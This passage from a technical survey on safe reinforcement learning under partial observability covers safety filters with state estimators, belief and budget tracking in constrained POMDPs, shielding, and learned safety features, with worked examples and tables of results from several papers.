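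Mousavi and colleagues demonstrate this on a model of an aircraft whose sideways slip must stay within 0.25 degrees. The sensors do not measure one combination of slip, roll and yaw, which decays at a rate of 1.39 per second. With constants 2 and 4, the filter needs an estimator with a memory of past readings. No estimator of the kind they study can guarantee that its error shrinks faster than 1.39 per second, a rate that halves the error about every half second. With constants 1.39 and 4, the filter can compute $z$ directly from the two current sensor readings. In simulation, the pilot's command alone would have produced a slip of about 1.45 degrees, and both versions of the filter kept the slip within the limit.

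So whether a safety filter needs memory can depend on how its designer sets it up, even with the same aircraft and sensors. This result is strong but narrow, because it assumes known linear equations, no disturbances or sensor noise, and that some action always satisfies the filter. It also covers only the information the filter needs, and the policy that proposes the actions may need much more to perform well.

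### Acting on an estimate

Overestimating $z$ is dangerous because the filter may then allow too high an acceleration, whereas underestimating it only makes the filter more cautious. Mousavi and colleagues therefore need only a known bound $\rho(t)$ on how far the estimate can exceed the true value. Subtracting $\rho(t)$ from the estimate keeps the guarantee. If the cart's speed estimate might be 0.5 m/s too low and its position is known exactly, the filter has to reduce the permitted acceleration by 1.5 m/s², though this reduction shrinks as the estimate improves.

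With only a speed sensor, $\rho$ would never shrink to zero. A cart that might start 5 metres closer to the wall than estimated can still be safe, but it must always keep an extra 5 metres from the wall.

Designers often skip this correction and treat the estimate as exact. Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, show how this can fail in a simulation of a cart that has a position limit and measures only its position. Their observer, a program that estimates the state, runs a model of the cart alongside the cart itself and adjusts the model whenever the predicted and measured positions differ. When a standard barrier filter used the estimate as if it were exact, the cart broke the limit.

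They propose two remedies, both of which kept the cart safe. One subtracts the largest possible effect of the estimation error from the barrier's value. The other chooses an action that would be safe for every state consistent with the estimate. They also find that if the error shrinks faster than the filter lets the system approach its limit, and the system starts with enough margin, the filter no longer needs the size of the error as an input.

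Agrawal and Panagou also flew a small real quadrotor on a figure-of-eight path that passed through a physical barrier, with a filter meant to stop it before the barrier. With the standard filter, the quadrotor slowed near the barrier but still crashed. It stayed clear of the barrier with the second remedy. Here the guarantee depended on the assumption that the true state lay within the estimator's 99.8 per cent confidence region.

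Wang and Xu (2021), in *Observer-based Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that robot arms often lack speed sensors, and that the speed sensors they do have usually give noisy signals. Their method also needs a known bound on the estimation error, but it learns to compensate for the error's effect on the motion while the system runs. They simulated one linear system with two limits, of relative degree one and two. In both cases, a filter that treated the estimate as exact broke the limit and theirs did not. Estimation errors therefore matter even when the constraint does not require any derivatives.

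### Speed from past positions

The simplest way to recover a missing speed is to subtract the last position from the current one and divide by the time between them. This amplifies noise. Suppose each position reading has an independent error of about 1 centimetre (one standard deviation), and the readings are 0.05 seconds apart. The error in the speed is then

$$\frac{\sqrt2\times 0.01}{0.05}\approx 0.28\ \text{m/s}$$

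For a cart at 8 m/s, the speed underestimate caused by the 1 centimetre of noise makes the calculated stopping distance about 45 centimetres too short.

Comparing readings that are further apart reduces the noise in the speed estimate but makes it out of date, because the estimate is an average over the interval. The table shows both errors for a cart whose speed changes by 5 m/s every second.

| Time between the two readings | Error from noise | Error from delay |
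|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.28 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 0.07 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.03 m/s | 1.25 m/s |

The delay makes the estimate too high while the cart is braking, which is safe, but too low while it is speeding up. An observer like Agrawal and Panagou's can avoid most of this delay because its prediction includes the acceleration the agent has commanded.

Each further derivative is much harder to estimate. Estimating the acceleration from three successive readings with the same noise gives an error of about 9.8 m/s², nearly twice the maximum deceleration the brakes can produce. If a constraint has relative degree three, a designer is probably better off adding an accelerometer.

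A learning agent can also use several recent observations, or a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, tested recurrent networks on simulated walking robots with either the positions or the speeds hidden. They note that when the speeds are hidden, the agent needs only a few past steps to work them out.

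In the position-only versions of Ant and Walker, recurrent agents even outperformed agents that saw the full state but had no memory. Since the full state contains everything the recurrent agents could infer, their advantage must have come from something else, such as the type of network. Tao and colleagues wanted tasks in which extra information clearly helps, and they kept only two of these walking tasks for their benchmark, both with the positions hidden. This fits the cart example, where an agent can work out the speed from position readings but can't work out the position from speed readings.

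These results suggest that recurrent networks can work without speed sensors, but Tao and colleagues measured reward, not safety. A walking robot that slightly misjudges its speed may lose little reward, but the same error can make a cart hit the wall if it brakes at the last possible moment.

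## Belief and memory when the danger is hidden

An agent can work out a cart's speed from a few position readings, but some hidden facts never become certain, however many readings it takes. Ho and colleagues describe a rover in a cave with two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 per cent chance of being rocky, while the rover knows that tunnel B is clear. Driving over rocks damages the wheels and incurs a cost of 10, and the expected total cost must stay within 5. The rover's terrain readings are correct 80 per cent of the time.

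Suppose the rover takes three readings of tunnel A, with independent errors, and gets "rocky", "rocky" and "clear", in that order. If it uses only the latest reading, it will estimate the chance of rocks at 20 per cent and the expected cost of A at 2. If it uses all three, it will estimate the chance at 80 per cent and the expected cost at 8.

The latest observation is therefore a poor substitute for the state in a CPOMDP. The belief can replace the state, as in an ordinary POMDP, because it takes every observation into account. A limit on expected cost still needs no extra variable, since the argument about discounted frequencies also works for beliefs. A designer can also constrain the belief itself, for example by letting the rover enter a tunnel only if it is at least 95 per cent sure that the tunnel is clear. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents by Distilling Belief-Space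 Task and Motion* (2026) trains agents to satisfy constraints on beliefs.

### Costs the agent never observes

A limit that every run must meet is harder, because the agent has to know how much cost it has already incurred. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) points out that a decision-maker can know the cost of every action in every state and still not know the cost it has just incurred, because it doesn't know which state it was in. A simulator can report wheel damage during training, but a real rover may have no sensor for it, and without one the rover can't update its remaining budget $z$.

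If the environment does report costs while the agent is in use, the agent can subtract them from its budget. It should also treat them as evidence, since a cost of 10 in tunnel A shows that the tunnel is rocky.

Without that report, the agent needs a joint probability distribution over what it has spent and the hidden state. Say a robot must cross two corridors with a budget of 5, and crossing broken glass, which it can't detect, costs 3. In one building, either both corridors have glass or neither does, with equal probability. In another, exactly one corridor has glass, and it is equally likely to be either. After the first corridor, the robot's separate estimates are the same in both buildings: a 50 per cent chance that it has spent 3, and a 50 per cent chance of glass ahead. But in the first building, crossing the second corridor has a 50 per cent chance of taking the total to 6, which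 is over budget, while in the second building the total is always 3.

Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, therefore use the joint distribution of the hidden state and the accumulated cost. Let $x$ be the part of the state the agent observes, $y$ the hidden part and $s$ the cost so far. When there are finitely many possibilities, the update after action $a$ at step $t$ is

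$$\mu'(y',s')\ \propto\sum_{\substack{y,\,s:\\ s+\gamma^t c(x,y,a)=s'}}\Pr(x',y'\mid x,y,a)\,\mu(y,s)$$

Each pair $(y,s)$ adds its own cost to its own running total, and pairs that fit the new observation $x'$ gain weight.

Bäuerle and Rieder prove that for finite episodes, some optimal policy needs only $x$, this distribution and the current discount $\gamma^t$. Their objective is the expected value of a continuous, strictly increasing function of the total cost, which can give very costly runs extra weight. A hard budget corresponds to a function that jumps at the limit, so their optimality theorem doesn't cover it. But the rule for updating the distribution doesn't involve the objective, so the distribution still gives the probability that the agent is over budget.

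The joint distribution can be large. A robot on a grid of 49 cells needs 49 probabilities for its position, but 49,049 if it also tracks 1,001 levels of cost. A particle filter can approximate the distribution with less computation by representing it as a set of sampled states, each with its own running total of cost. If the cost depends only on what the agent can see, the agent knows the total and needs only an ordinary belief over the rest of the state.

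Sometimes nobody measures the cost, even in training. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) use recordings of an expert doing the task safely to judge which states are safe.

### Meeting the limit only on average

An expected constraint avoids all this bookkeeping, but the cave shows what it allows. Before any reading, the expected cost of tunnel A is exactly 5. Consider a rover that takes one reading and then enters A whatever the result:

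| Reading | Probability | Belief that A is rocky | Expected cost of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rocky" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| "Clear" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |

The average cost is 5, so the plan meets the limit. It is also the optimal plan, with an expected reward of 12, in the simplified version that Ho and colleagues analyse, where the alternative route also has a cost. Yet in half of all runs, the rover reads "rocky" and drives in anyway despite an expected cost of 8, even though it could still take a route that meets the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

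The delivery robot that tossed a coin between road and gravel exploited the same loophole, with runs under the limit making up for runs over it. The rover's randomness comes from its sensor readings rather than a coin toss, so banning randomised policies doesn't solve the problem.

It also breaks optimal substructure, the property that the best overall plan contains the best plan for each of its parts. Planning algorithms rely on this property to solve later decisions first and work backwards. In the cave, whether the rover may enter A after reading "rocky" depends on what it would have done after reading "clear". If its plan for "clear" had an expected cost of 6 instead of 2, the average would be 7, and entering after "rocky" would no longer be allowed. The planner therefore has to settle both decisions together, even though only one of the readings will occur.

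Replanning after the reading doesn't fix this. A rover that reads "rocky" and then applies the limit of 5 again will turn away from A, but it has already given up a better first move. In the simplified problem, a planner that did this earned 6.12 on average, while taking the other route from the start would have earned 10.

### An allowance that depends on the history

Ho and colleagues propose applying the limit after every possible history, not only at the start. Let $C(b,a)$ be the expected cost of action $a$ under belief $b$. The agent carries an allowance $A_t$, which follows the same kind of update as $z$ but subtracts the expected cost instead of the actual one:

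$$A_0=d,\qquad A_{t+1}=\frac{A_t-C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}$$

At every step, the expected remaining cost must be at most $A_t$. In the cave, with no discounting, the allowance is still 5 after the reading. The rover may therefore enter A after "clear", at an expected cost of 2, but not after "rocky". If it takes tunnel B otherwise, it damages its wheels in 10 per cent of runs instead of 50 per cent. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, it could never enter A, because no number of "clear" readings can rule out rocks.

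The pair $(b_t,A_t)$ has the Markov property. Ho and colleagues also prove that planning backwards works again and that, if any policy meets the constraints, some optimal policy is deterministic. Randomising no longer helps because every action the policy might pick must fit the allowance on its own.

The allowance also has a weakness, because the agent never revises past deductions when it learns more about the hidden state. Suppose the rover enters A after reading "clear", which reduces its allowance by 2, to 3. If violent shaking then makes it nearly certain that it is driving over rocks, its belief changes, but its allowance stays at 3 even though the true cost was 10. The allowance therefore limits only the risk as the agent judged it at each decision. Tracking the joint distribution of hidden state and accumulated cost would correct this by moving the estimated cost close to 10.

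The planning algorithm ARCS needs a complete model with all transition and observation probabilities and costs. It grows a tree of possible histories, stores the belief and allowance at each point, and cuts any branch whose lowest possible expected cost exceeds the allowance. If it finishes, its policy meets every constraint and comes within a chosen tolerance of the best reward, but on some problems it may never finish.

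The researchers compared ARCS with CGCP, a planner for the ordinary expected constraint, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. In the table, a violation is a run in which the allowance falls below zero. ARCS had no violations on any task. In Tiger, the agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, and in RockSample, a rover collects rocks of uncertain value. Tunnels is a larger version of the cave.

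| Task | CGCP: violations | CGCP: reward | Replanning: violations | Replanning: reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| RockSample, small | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| RockSample, large | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
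| Tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

The violation rate measures CGCP against a rule it wasn't designed to follow, and a rate of zero doesn't mean zero damage, because the allowance is based on expected costs. The behaviour in Tunnels is more informative, since CGCP entered tunnel A 51 per cent of the time even after observing that it was rocky, while ARCS never entered it.

Tracking the allowance also slows planning, because ARCS treats the same belief with two different allowances as two states. The researchers raised the limit on the medium RockSample task to 1,000 so that it no longer restricted the policy. After 1,000 seconds, ARCS had found a policy worth 15.3, while CGCP and a planner with no constraints had both reached 24.0.

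### A window of recent observations

An agent can compute an exact belief only if it knows the probabilities of every transition and observation. A simpler approach is to remember the last few observations and actions and treat them as the state. Zaccaria and colleagues analyse this approach for CPOMDPs. For a window of length $l$, the state is

$$g_t=(o_{t-l},a_{t-l},\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$$

Unlike the belief, a window is usually not a sufficient state, because an older observation may still matter. How much it matters depends on a property called filter stability. Take two histories $h$ and $h'$ that lead to different beliefs, and add the same action and observation to both. Filter stability requires the beliefs to move closer together by at least a fixed factor:

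$$\|b^{h,a,o}-b^{h',a,o}\|\ \le\ (1-\kappa)\,\|b^{h}-b^{h'}\|,\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

The distance here is total variation, which is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs with no state in common. After $l$ steps, the belief computed from the window is therefore within $(1-\kappa)^l$ of the belief computed from the full history.

This limits the error in any policy's expected total reward or cost. If each step's reward and cost lie between 0 and 1, misjudging the state changes the expected cost of the current step by at most $2(1-\kappa)^l$. It also changes the probabilities of the next observation by at most $2(1-\kappa)^l$ in total, and each of these leads to a future worth at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The largest possible error $\Delta$ therefore satisfies

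$$\Delta\ \le\ 2(1-\kappa)^l+\gamma\,\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{1-\gamma}+\gamma\Delta$$

where the last term is the same error one step later. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound

$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\kappa=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $l=10$, the error is at most about 0.195, compared with a maximum total cost of 10. With $l=4$, the bound is 12.5, which is uninformative because it exceeds that maximum.

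An agent that meets the limit $d$ according to the window model may still exceed it in reality by up to $\delta(l)$. Zaccaria and colleagues show that tightening the limit to $d-\delta(l)$ removes this risk. With a limit of 0.692, as in their experiments, and an error of 0.195, the tightened limit would be 0.497.

Tightening reduces the reward the agent can earn. Suppose the safest policy costs $\xi$ less than the limit, with $\xi>2\delta(l)$. The best reward in the tightened window model is then below the true optimum by at most

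$$\delta(l)+\frac{2\delta(l)}{(1-\gamma)\,(\xi-2\delta(l))}$$

With $\xi=0.475$, roughly the slack in the experiments, the bound on reward is about 46 for $l=10$, which is too loose to be useful because the total reward can't exceed 10. For $l=15$ it falls to 0.27. The bound on safety therefore becomes useful with shorter windows than the bound on reward.

Long windows require much more memory, however, because the algorithm keeps a separate entry for each possible window. With five possible observations and four actions, there are about 842,000 possible windows for $l=4$ and about 54 trillion for $l=10$.

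Some hazards don't satisfy filter stability. If one rover believes tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and both drive through a passage that tells them nothing about A, their beliefs stay equally far apart. No positive $\kappa$ satisfies the condition, and a rover with a short window will forget its terrain reading. Accumulated cost has the same problem, because a cost incurred at the first step still counts at the last. An agent that must keep every run within a budget would need to track its accumulated cost separately from the window.

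The learning algorithm alternates between making higher-value actions more likely and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. Zaccaria and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds, the average loss of reward and the average constraint violation shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, down to a level set by the window error and any error in estimating values. They describe this as the first guarantee for learning in CPOMDPs that bounds both quantities after a finite number of rounds. The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, so the final policy may still break the limit.

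The experiments use a 7-by-7 grid with unsafe cells between the start and the goal. The agent doesn't see its position, only one of five signals: safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal. The signal is random 10% of the time, and the move is random 30% of the time. Each step on an unsafe cell adds a cost of 1, and each step at the goal gives a reward of 1.

To measure the price of not seeing the position, the researchers first computed three reference policies with full knowledge of the model:

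| What the policy observes | Limit on cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy signals | 0.692 | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Noisy signals | none | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Exact position | 0.692 | 4.162 | 0.692 |

The constrained policy that observed the agent's position earned more reward than the unconstrained policy that didn't, at about half the cost. With only noisy signals, the constrained policy was more cautious and, from some unsafe cells, headed for the edge of the grid instead of the central corridor. The first row is an approximation. It also has the loophole from the cave, since the agent chooses at random at the start of each episode between a policy that meets the limit and one that exceeds it.

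The learning algorithm did better with longer windows:

| Window length $l$ | Possible windows | Average reward | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.599 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 105 | 1.885 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2,105 | 2.750 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 42,105 | 3.175 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 842,105 | 3.329 | 0.237 |

With only the latest signal ($l=0$), the agent earned less than half as much reward as with the longest window ($l=4$), and its cost was almost twice the limit. Even with $l=4$, the cost was 34 per cent over the limit. These figures are averages over the policies from all 10,000 rounds, starting with one that acts at random, so early mistakes raise the average cost. The researchers also didn't tighten the threshold in these runs, because they didn't know $\kappa$. When they tightened it for $l=3$ in a separate test, both cost and reward fell.

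### A state learned from images

A window of camera images has far too many possible values to list in a table. In 2022, Hogewind and colleagues introduced Safe SLAC, which trains a neural network to compress the images and actions so far into a latent state, a list of 232 numbers used in place of the true state. The network learns to do this by predicting the next image, the reward and the cost. Predicting the cost matters because a hazard may cover only a few pixels, and a network trained only to reproduce images could ignore it with little increase in error. A safety critic uses the latent state to predict the total future cost.

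Safe SLAC needs no map or transition probabilities, but the environment must report costs during training. Because it also begins with 60,000 steps of random actions, it can't prevent violations while it learns. The trained agent can act on images alone, without observing costs. That suits its constraint, which limits only the average cost. Its training doesn't require the latent state to record how much cost the agent has already accumulated.

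The researchers first tried to set the Lagrange multiplier from the safety critic's predictions, but these were so biased that the agent never learned a safe policy. Using the actual cost of each training episode instead worked. A learned estimate of cost can therefore be accurate enough to guide the agent's actions but too inaccurate for checking whether the agent meets the cost limit.

They tested the method on six Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25, using three random seeds. It met the budget on nearly all of them. On the task with a four-legged robot, it went slightly over until they made the multiplier adjust faster, which also lowered the reward. On the one task where they compared policy inputs, a policy given the latent state earned more reward than one given a short history of images and actions, and both were safe.

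The method had the most trouble in a task where the robot must push a box to a goal. The box blocks the camera, so the robot has to rely on memory. The learned policy was safe but did very little of the task, while older methods with access to other sensors earned much more reward.

Miranda and Bernardino, in *Distributional Safety Critic for Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, extended the method with a critic that predicts the whole distribution of future costs. They hoped to set the multiplier using the worst part of that distribution, but training became unstable whenever they relied on stored experience, so they too had to use the actual costs of recent episodes. Their agent learned a safe policy in three of four tasks.

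### Shields that track every possible state

If a violation is unacceptable even during training, the agent needs some knowledge in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that lists which transitions and observations are possible but not how likely they are. A program uses this model to track the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in. A shield then blocks any action that could lead to a belief support from which the agent can no longer be certain of staying safe and reaching its goal.

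For a guarantee of this kind, the probabilities don't matter. If some policy is certain to succeed from one belief, some policy is certain to succeed from every belief with the same support. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do.

The same property makes shields very cautious. In the cave, either reading can occur whether or not tunnel A is rocky, so both possibilities stay in the support forever. A shield against rocks would never let the rover into A, even after 20 "clear" readings. It would let the rover in only if the sensor never reported "clear" for a rocky tunnel.

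Shields can also handle a budget that the agent can't measure exactly. In one test task, Refuel, a rover must cross a grid without running out of battery, with only noisy information about its position and charge. The belief support includes every combination of position and charge that the rover might have, and the shield allows only actions that are safe for all of them. The support is therefore the joint distribution of state and spent cost with the probabilities removed.

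Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks. The table shows the number of episodes with a violation for one learning algorithm, averaged over the tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

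In the last two rows, the shield was fully active for the first 1,000 episodes. Gradually fading it out let the agent learn to avoid most of the actions the shield had blocked.

The researchers also gave the agent the belief support as an extra input without using a shield. The agent learned faster than with raw observations but still broke the safety rules. The support describes where the agent might be, but without a shield the agent has to try actions to learn which ones are dangerous from there.

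The shield also often helped the agent complete its task. In a maze of traps, an agent choosing random actions crashed after about 12 steps, while one choosing at random among the actions the shield allowed reached the exit after about 47. But in Evade, where the agent must escape a faster robot, an agent choosing at random among the allowed actions reached the goal only 8 per cent of the time. The agent in Evade can also scan the whole grid instead of moving, which narrows down where the other robot might be. When the shield blocks the way forward, a scan can make it safe to move again.

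When no scan is available, the designer can accept a small risk instead of requiring certainty. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) represents the belief with a particle filter and uses a safety filter that requires the robot to stay safe in each time interval with a set probability. The required probability was 0.99 in two tasks. In the third, uncertainty about the starting position kept the robot from moving until the researchers lowered the requirement to 0.9. If every interval carried the full 10 per cent risk independently, the robot would have a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten intervals safely.

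## Learned safety features added to the observation

Shields and exact beliefs need a model of the environment. An agent without one can still learn from its own accidents to estimate how close a state is to danger, and add that estimate to its observation.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, first tested whether such an estimate would help if the agent were given it directly. They used a grid world in which the agent must cross an island without stepping into the water. Stepping into the water incurs a penalty and ends the episode, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. The agent sees an image of the whole island. The researchers picked one of four maps at random for each episode to keep the agent from memorising a route. They trained DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for every action, with and without one extra input, the true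 distance to the nearest water cell in grid steps.

The agent could work out the distance from the image, but DQN succeeded only when it was given the distance directly. It then learned low values for cells next to the water and high values for cells three steps away, explored widely and found the best route. Without the distance, DQN learned low values everywhere and avoided the water by moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out.

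### Predicting the steps to the next cost

Most environments don't supply the distance to the next cost, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to predict it. Their steps-to-cost network takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each number of steps until the next cost, up to a safety horizon $H$.

The labels come from the agent's own episodes. If a cost occurs at step 50, the state at step 44 gets the label 6. If an episode has no cost at all, every state in it gets the label $H$, which here means "safe as far ahead as the network looks". For a state $s$ with label $\delta(s)$ and predicted probabilities $p_t(s)$, the loss is

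$$\mathcal{L}(s)=-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}[\delta(s)=t]\,\log p_t(s)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the label equals $t$ and 0 otherwise, so the loss is small when the network gives the actual label a high probability.

Grouping the steps into bins of four keeps the feature short. The horizon is 80 steps in Safety Gym, which gives 20 numbers, and 40 steps elsewhere, which gives 10. The policy's input is the state followed by these numbers.

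Suppose an agent with a horizon of 40 steps has passed the same spot ten times. On three visits a cost followed after 6 steps, on two it followed after 15, and on the other five the episode had no cost. The best prediction is then a probability of 0.3 for the second bin, 0.2 for the fourth and 0.5 for the last.

The steps-to-cost network's estimates depend on how the agent behaved, because the network learns from what happened to earlier drivers. A car parked half a metre from a barrier would look safe if every earlier driver had left it there. The safety value function of Tan and colleagues instead describes what the best possible driver could still avoid.

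The network trains on data from recent policies as well as the current one, and a fixed-size buffer discards the oldest data. Older policies visited more kinds of state, but data from very old ones is of little use for predicting what will happen to the current agent.

The feature does not capture hazards beyond its horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in a hazard. Once the agent enters the track, it can no longer avoid the hazard, but the feature represents the state at the entrance as safe because the cost is too many steps away. On a driving task, longer horizons helped up to about 50 steps, and smaller bins also helped.

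### Results with and without the feature

The researchers added the feature to several existing algorithms and trained each version with five random seeds. This table shows the results for CPO. In the hand task, a simulated hand must turn a pen without dropping it. In PointButton1, a small robot must press the right buttons while avoiding hazards and moving objects.

| Task | Score: CPO | Score: with feature | Harm in training: CPO | Harm in training: with feature |
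|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 drops |
| Driving | 9% success | 47% success | total cost 2,715 | total cost 1,997 |
| PointGoal1 | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 per 100 steps |
| PointButton1 | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 per 100 steps |

They ran the same comparison for PID Lagrangian, Sauté RL and CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost. In all 16 pairs of algorithm and task, the version with the feature had a better score and did less harm. Many of the gains are smaller than the spread between seeds (the driving success rate of 47 per cent has a standard deviation of 34 points), so the consistency across pairs is more convincing than any single result.

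The feature can't prevent the first accidents, because the network needs accidents to learn from. The hand still dropped the pen thousands of times.

Sauté RL kept costs lowest in the two Safety Gym tasks but did badly on the other two. In the driving task, its total cost was 10,170, more than three times that of any other method. Mani and colleagues suggest that this is because the remaining budget $z$ doesn't change until a violation occurs, so the agent has no warning from $z$ before a collision that uses up the whole budget. Adding the steps-to-cost feature to Sauté RL cut the number of dropped pens from 9,100 to 6,316, slightly fewer than CPO dropped without it.

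### Why a redundant feature can help

If the state is already sufficient, an extra feature can't improve the best possible policy, so any gain must come from easier learning.

Mani and colleagues attribute the gain to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on a network. An untrained agent fails often, and the penalties lower its value estimates for both safe and dangerous states. It then stops exploring, so it never gathers the experience that would correct those estimates. A closeness feature lets the agent link the penalties to the dangerous states.

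The island experiment fits this account, since the agent that didn't observe the distance explored at first and then stopped. Two other experiments are weaker evidence for it. Tightening CPO's cost limit on the hand task made the policies more cautious, and at a limit of 0.01 the hand learned not to move. But a tighter limit requires more caution whether the failures came early or late.

They also tried resetting DQN during training, an established remedy for primacy bias. The resets led to many more failures and little improvement in performance. If early failures alone were limiting the agent, resetting should have helped. Perhaps the reset agent received the same penalties and became overly cautious again. In that case, the main problem is that the agent can't distinguish dangerous states from safe ones when it fails, and the timing of the failures matters less.

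A simpler explanation is that the feature already contains part of what the agent would otherwise have to learn. On the island, every cell beside the water has a distance of 1 on all four maps, so the agent learns about all of these cells from a few failures. An agent that sees only the image has to discover what these cells have in common from the penalty alone. The steps-to-cost network also gets a label for every step of every episode, whereas most steps have a cost of zero and give a critic little information. Adding the feature only after the agent has become timid could separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't test this.

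A comparison of three features for CPO gives some further evidence:

- The probability of reaching a cost under the current policy, as a single number, did not help. The researchers' explanation is that CPO's cost critic already learns this quantity.
- A distribution over steps to cost, learned only from the current policy's episodes, did help.
- The full version, which also learns from earlier policies, helped most.

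The single probability failed, so adding a safety input is not enough by itself. But the agent may not need a whole distribution, because the island agent did very well with one number. That number was exact and stayed the same throughout training, while the probability shifted whenever the policy changed.

The feature can also carry over to a new task. With a frozen steps-to-cost network trained on PointButton1, a new policy on PointGoal1 learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than plain CPO. A network trained on PointGoal1 from the start led to better final performance, since the hazards in the two tasks are distributed differently. Fine-tuning the transferred network closed this gap, and the agent still met the limit sooner. In another test that also transferred the policy, the frozen network helped under cost limits other than the one used in its training. This makes sense because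 the network predicts when a cost will occur, not whether the total will exceed a budget.

### Features computed from a partial observation

The steps-to-cost network has no memory, so a feature it computes from one observation can't add information missing from that observation. Suppose a robot with a forward-facing camera has just driven past a hazard, which is now 3 steps behind it. The image looks the same as it would on an empty floor. If one in ten of the states that produce this image led to a cost 3 steps later, the network will predict a 10 per cent chance in both situations, which is too low near the hazard and too high on the empty floor. A belief or a learned latent state could do better by retaining information about the hazard from earlier observations.

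Mani and colleagues tested CPO on PointGoal1 with lidar readings, depth images and colour images. The lidar readings are short lists of distances, while the images are much larger.

| Sensor | Return: CPO | Return: with feature | Cost per 100 steps: CPO | Cost per 100 steps: with feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 6.45 | 11.63 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Depth image | 3.78 | 9.44 | 1.91 | 1.66 |
| Colour image | 2.54 | 8.13 | 2.00 | 1.70 |

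The feature cut the cost by about 7 per cent with lidar and 15 per cent with colour images, and the relative gain in return also grew with the size of the input. The agent with colour images and the feature scored higher than the agent with only lidar. This supports the view that the feature saves the agent from having to find the relevant pattern in a large input. The table can't show how well the feature works with hidden hazards, though, because the sensors differ in both the size of their input and what they can detect.

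### Feasibility scores

Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a longer and less readable feature. Their encoder turns the state into a list of 64 numbers, called an embedding, and the policy and critics read the state and the embedding together. (With images they read only the embedding, which has 128 numbers.)

Two training tasks shape the embedding. Given the embedding and the next few actions, one network must predict the embeddings that follow. A second network must predict a feasibility score, which is the largest discounted cost still to come:

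$$F^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\max_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The method assumes that every cost is 0 or 1. The largest discounted cost is then $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of steps until the next cost. With $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that will certainly incur its next cost in 10 steps scores 0.90, and one that will never incur a cost scores 0. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the score approaches the probability of at least one future cost.

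The score therefore reduces a steps-to-cost distribution to one number and loses some information. A cost that is certain to occur in 69 steps and a 50% chance of an immediate cost both give a score of 0.5, though an agent should respond to them very differently.

Cen and colleagues train the embedding to predict this score instead of the total future cost, which an ordinary critic predicts. They argue that the total is harder to learn because it fluctuates more, and they prove that the score changes less from step to step along any single run. But part of that advantage comes only from the score's smaller scale. Suppose the agent reaches a hazard after 10 steps and takes 5 steps to cross it. The future cost rises from 4.43 to 4.90 and then falls to zero, a total change of 5.37. The score rises from 0.90 to 1 and then falls to zero, a total change of 1.10. Dividing the future cost by its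 peak also gives a total change of 1.10.

Their experiments are more convincing. When they plotted rescaled learned estimates of both quantities over part of a map, the score was less noisy than the total cost and peaked at the four obstacles. They also tested how well a linear model could predict each quantity from the embeddings. An embedding trained on the score was clearly better for predicting the score than one trained on the total cost (an error of 0.139 against 0.217) and about as good for predicting the total cost (17.6 against 17.3).

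The next table shows results on two Safety Gym tasks with parts of the method removed. The base algorithm was a Lagrangian version of TD3, which learns from stored experience, and the cost limit was 10.

| Version | PointGoal2: reward | PointGoal2: cost | PointButton1: reward | PointButton1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.7 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| No prediction of the next embedding | 10.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
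| No feasibility score | 7.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Policy reads only the embedding | 5.9 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 9.6 |

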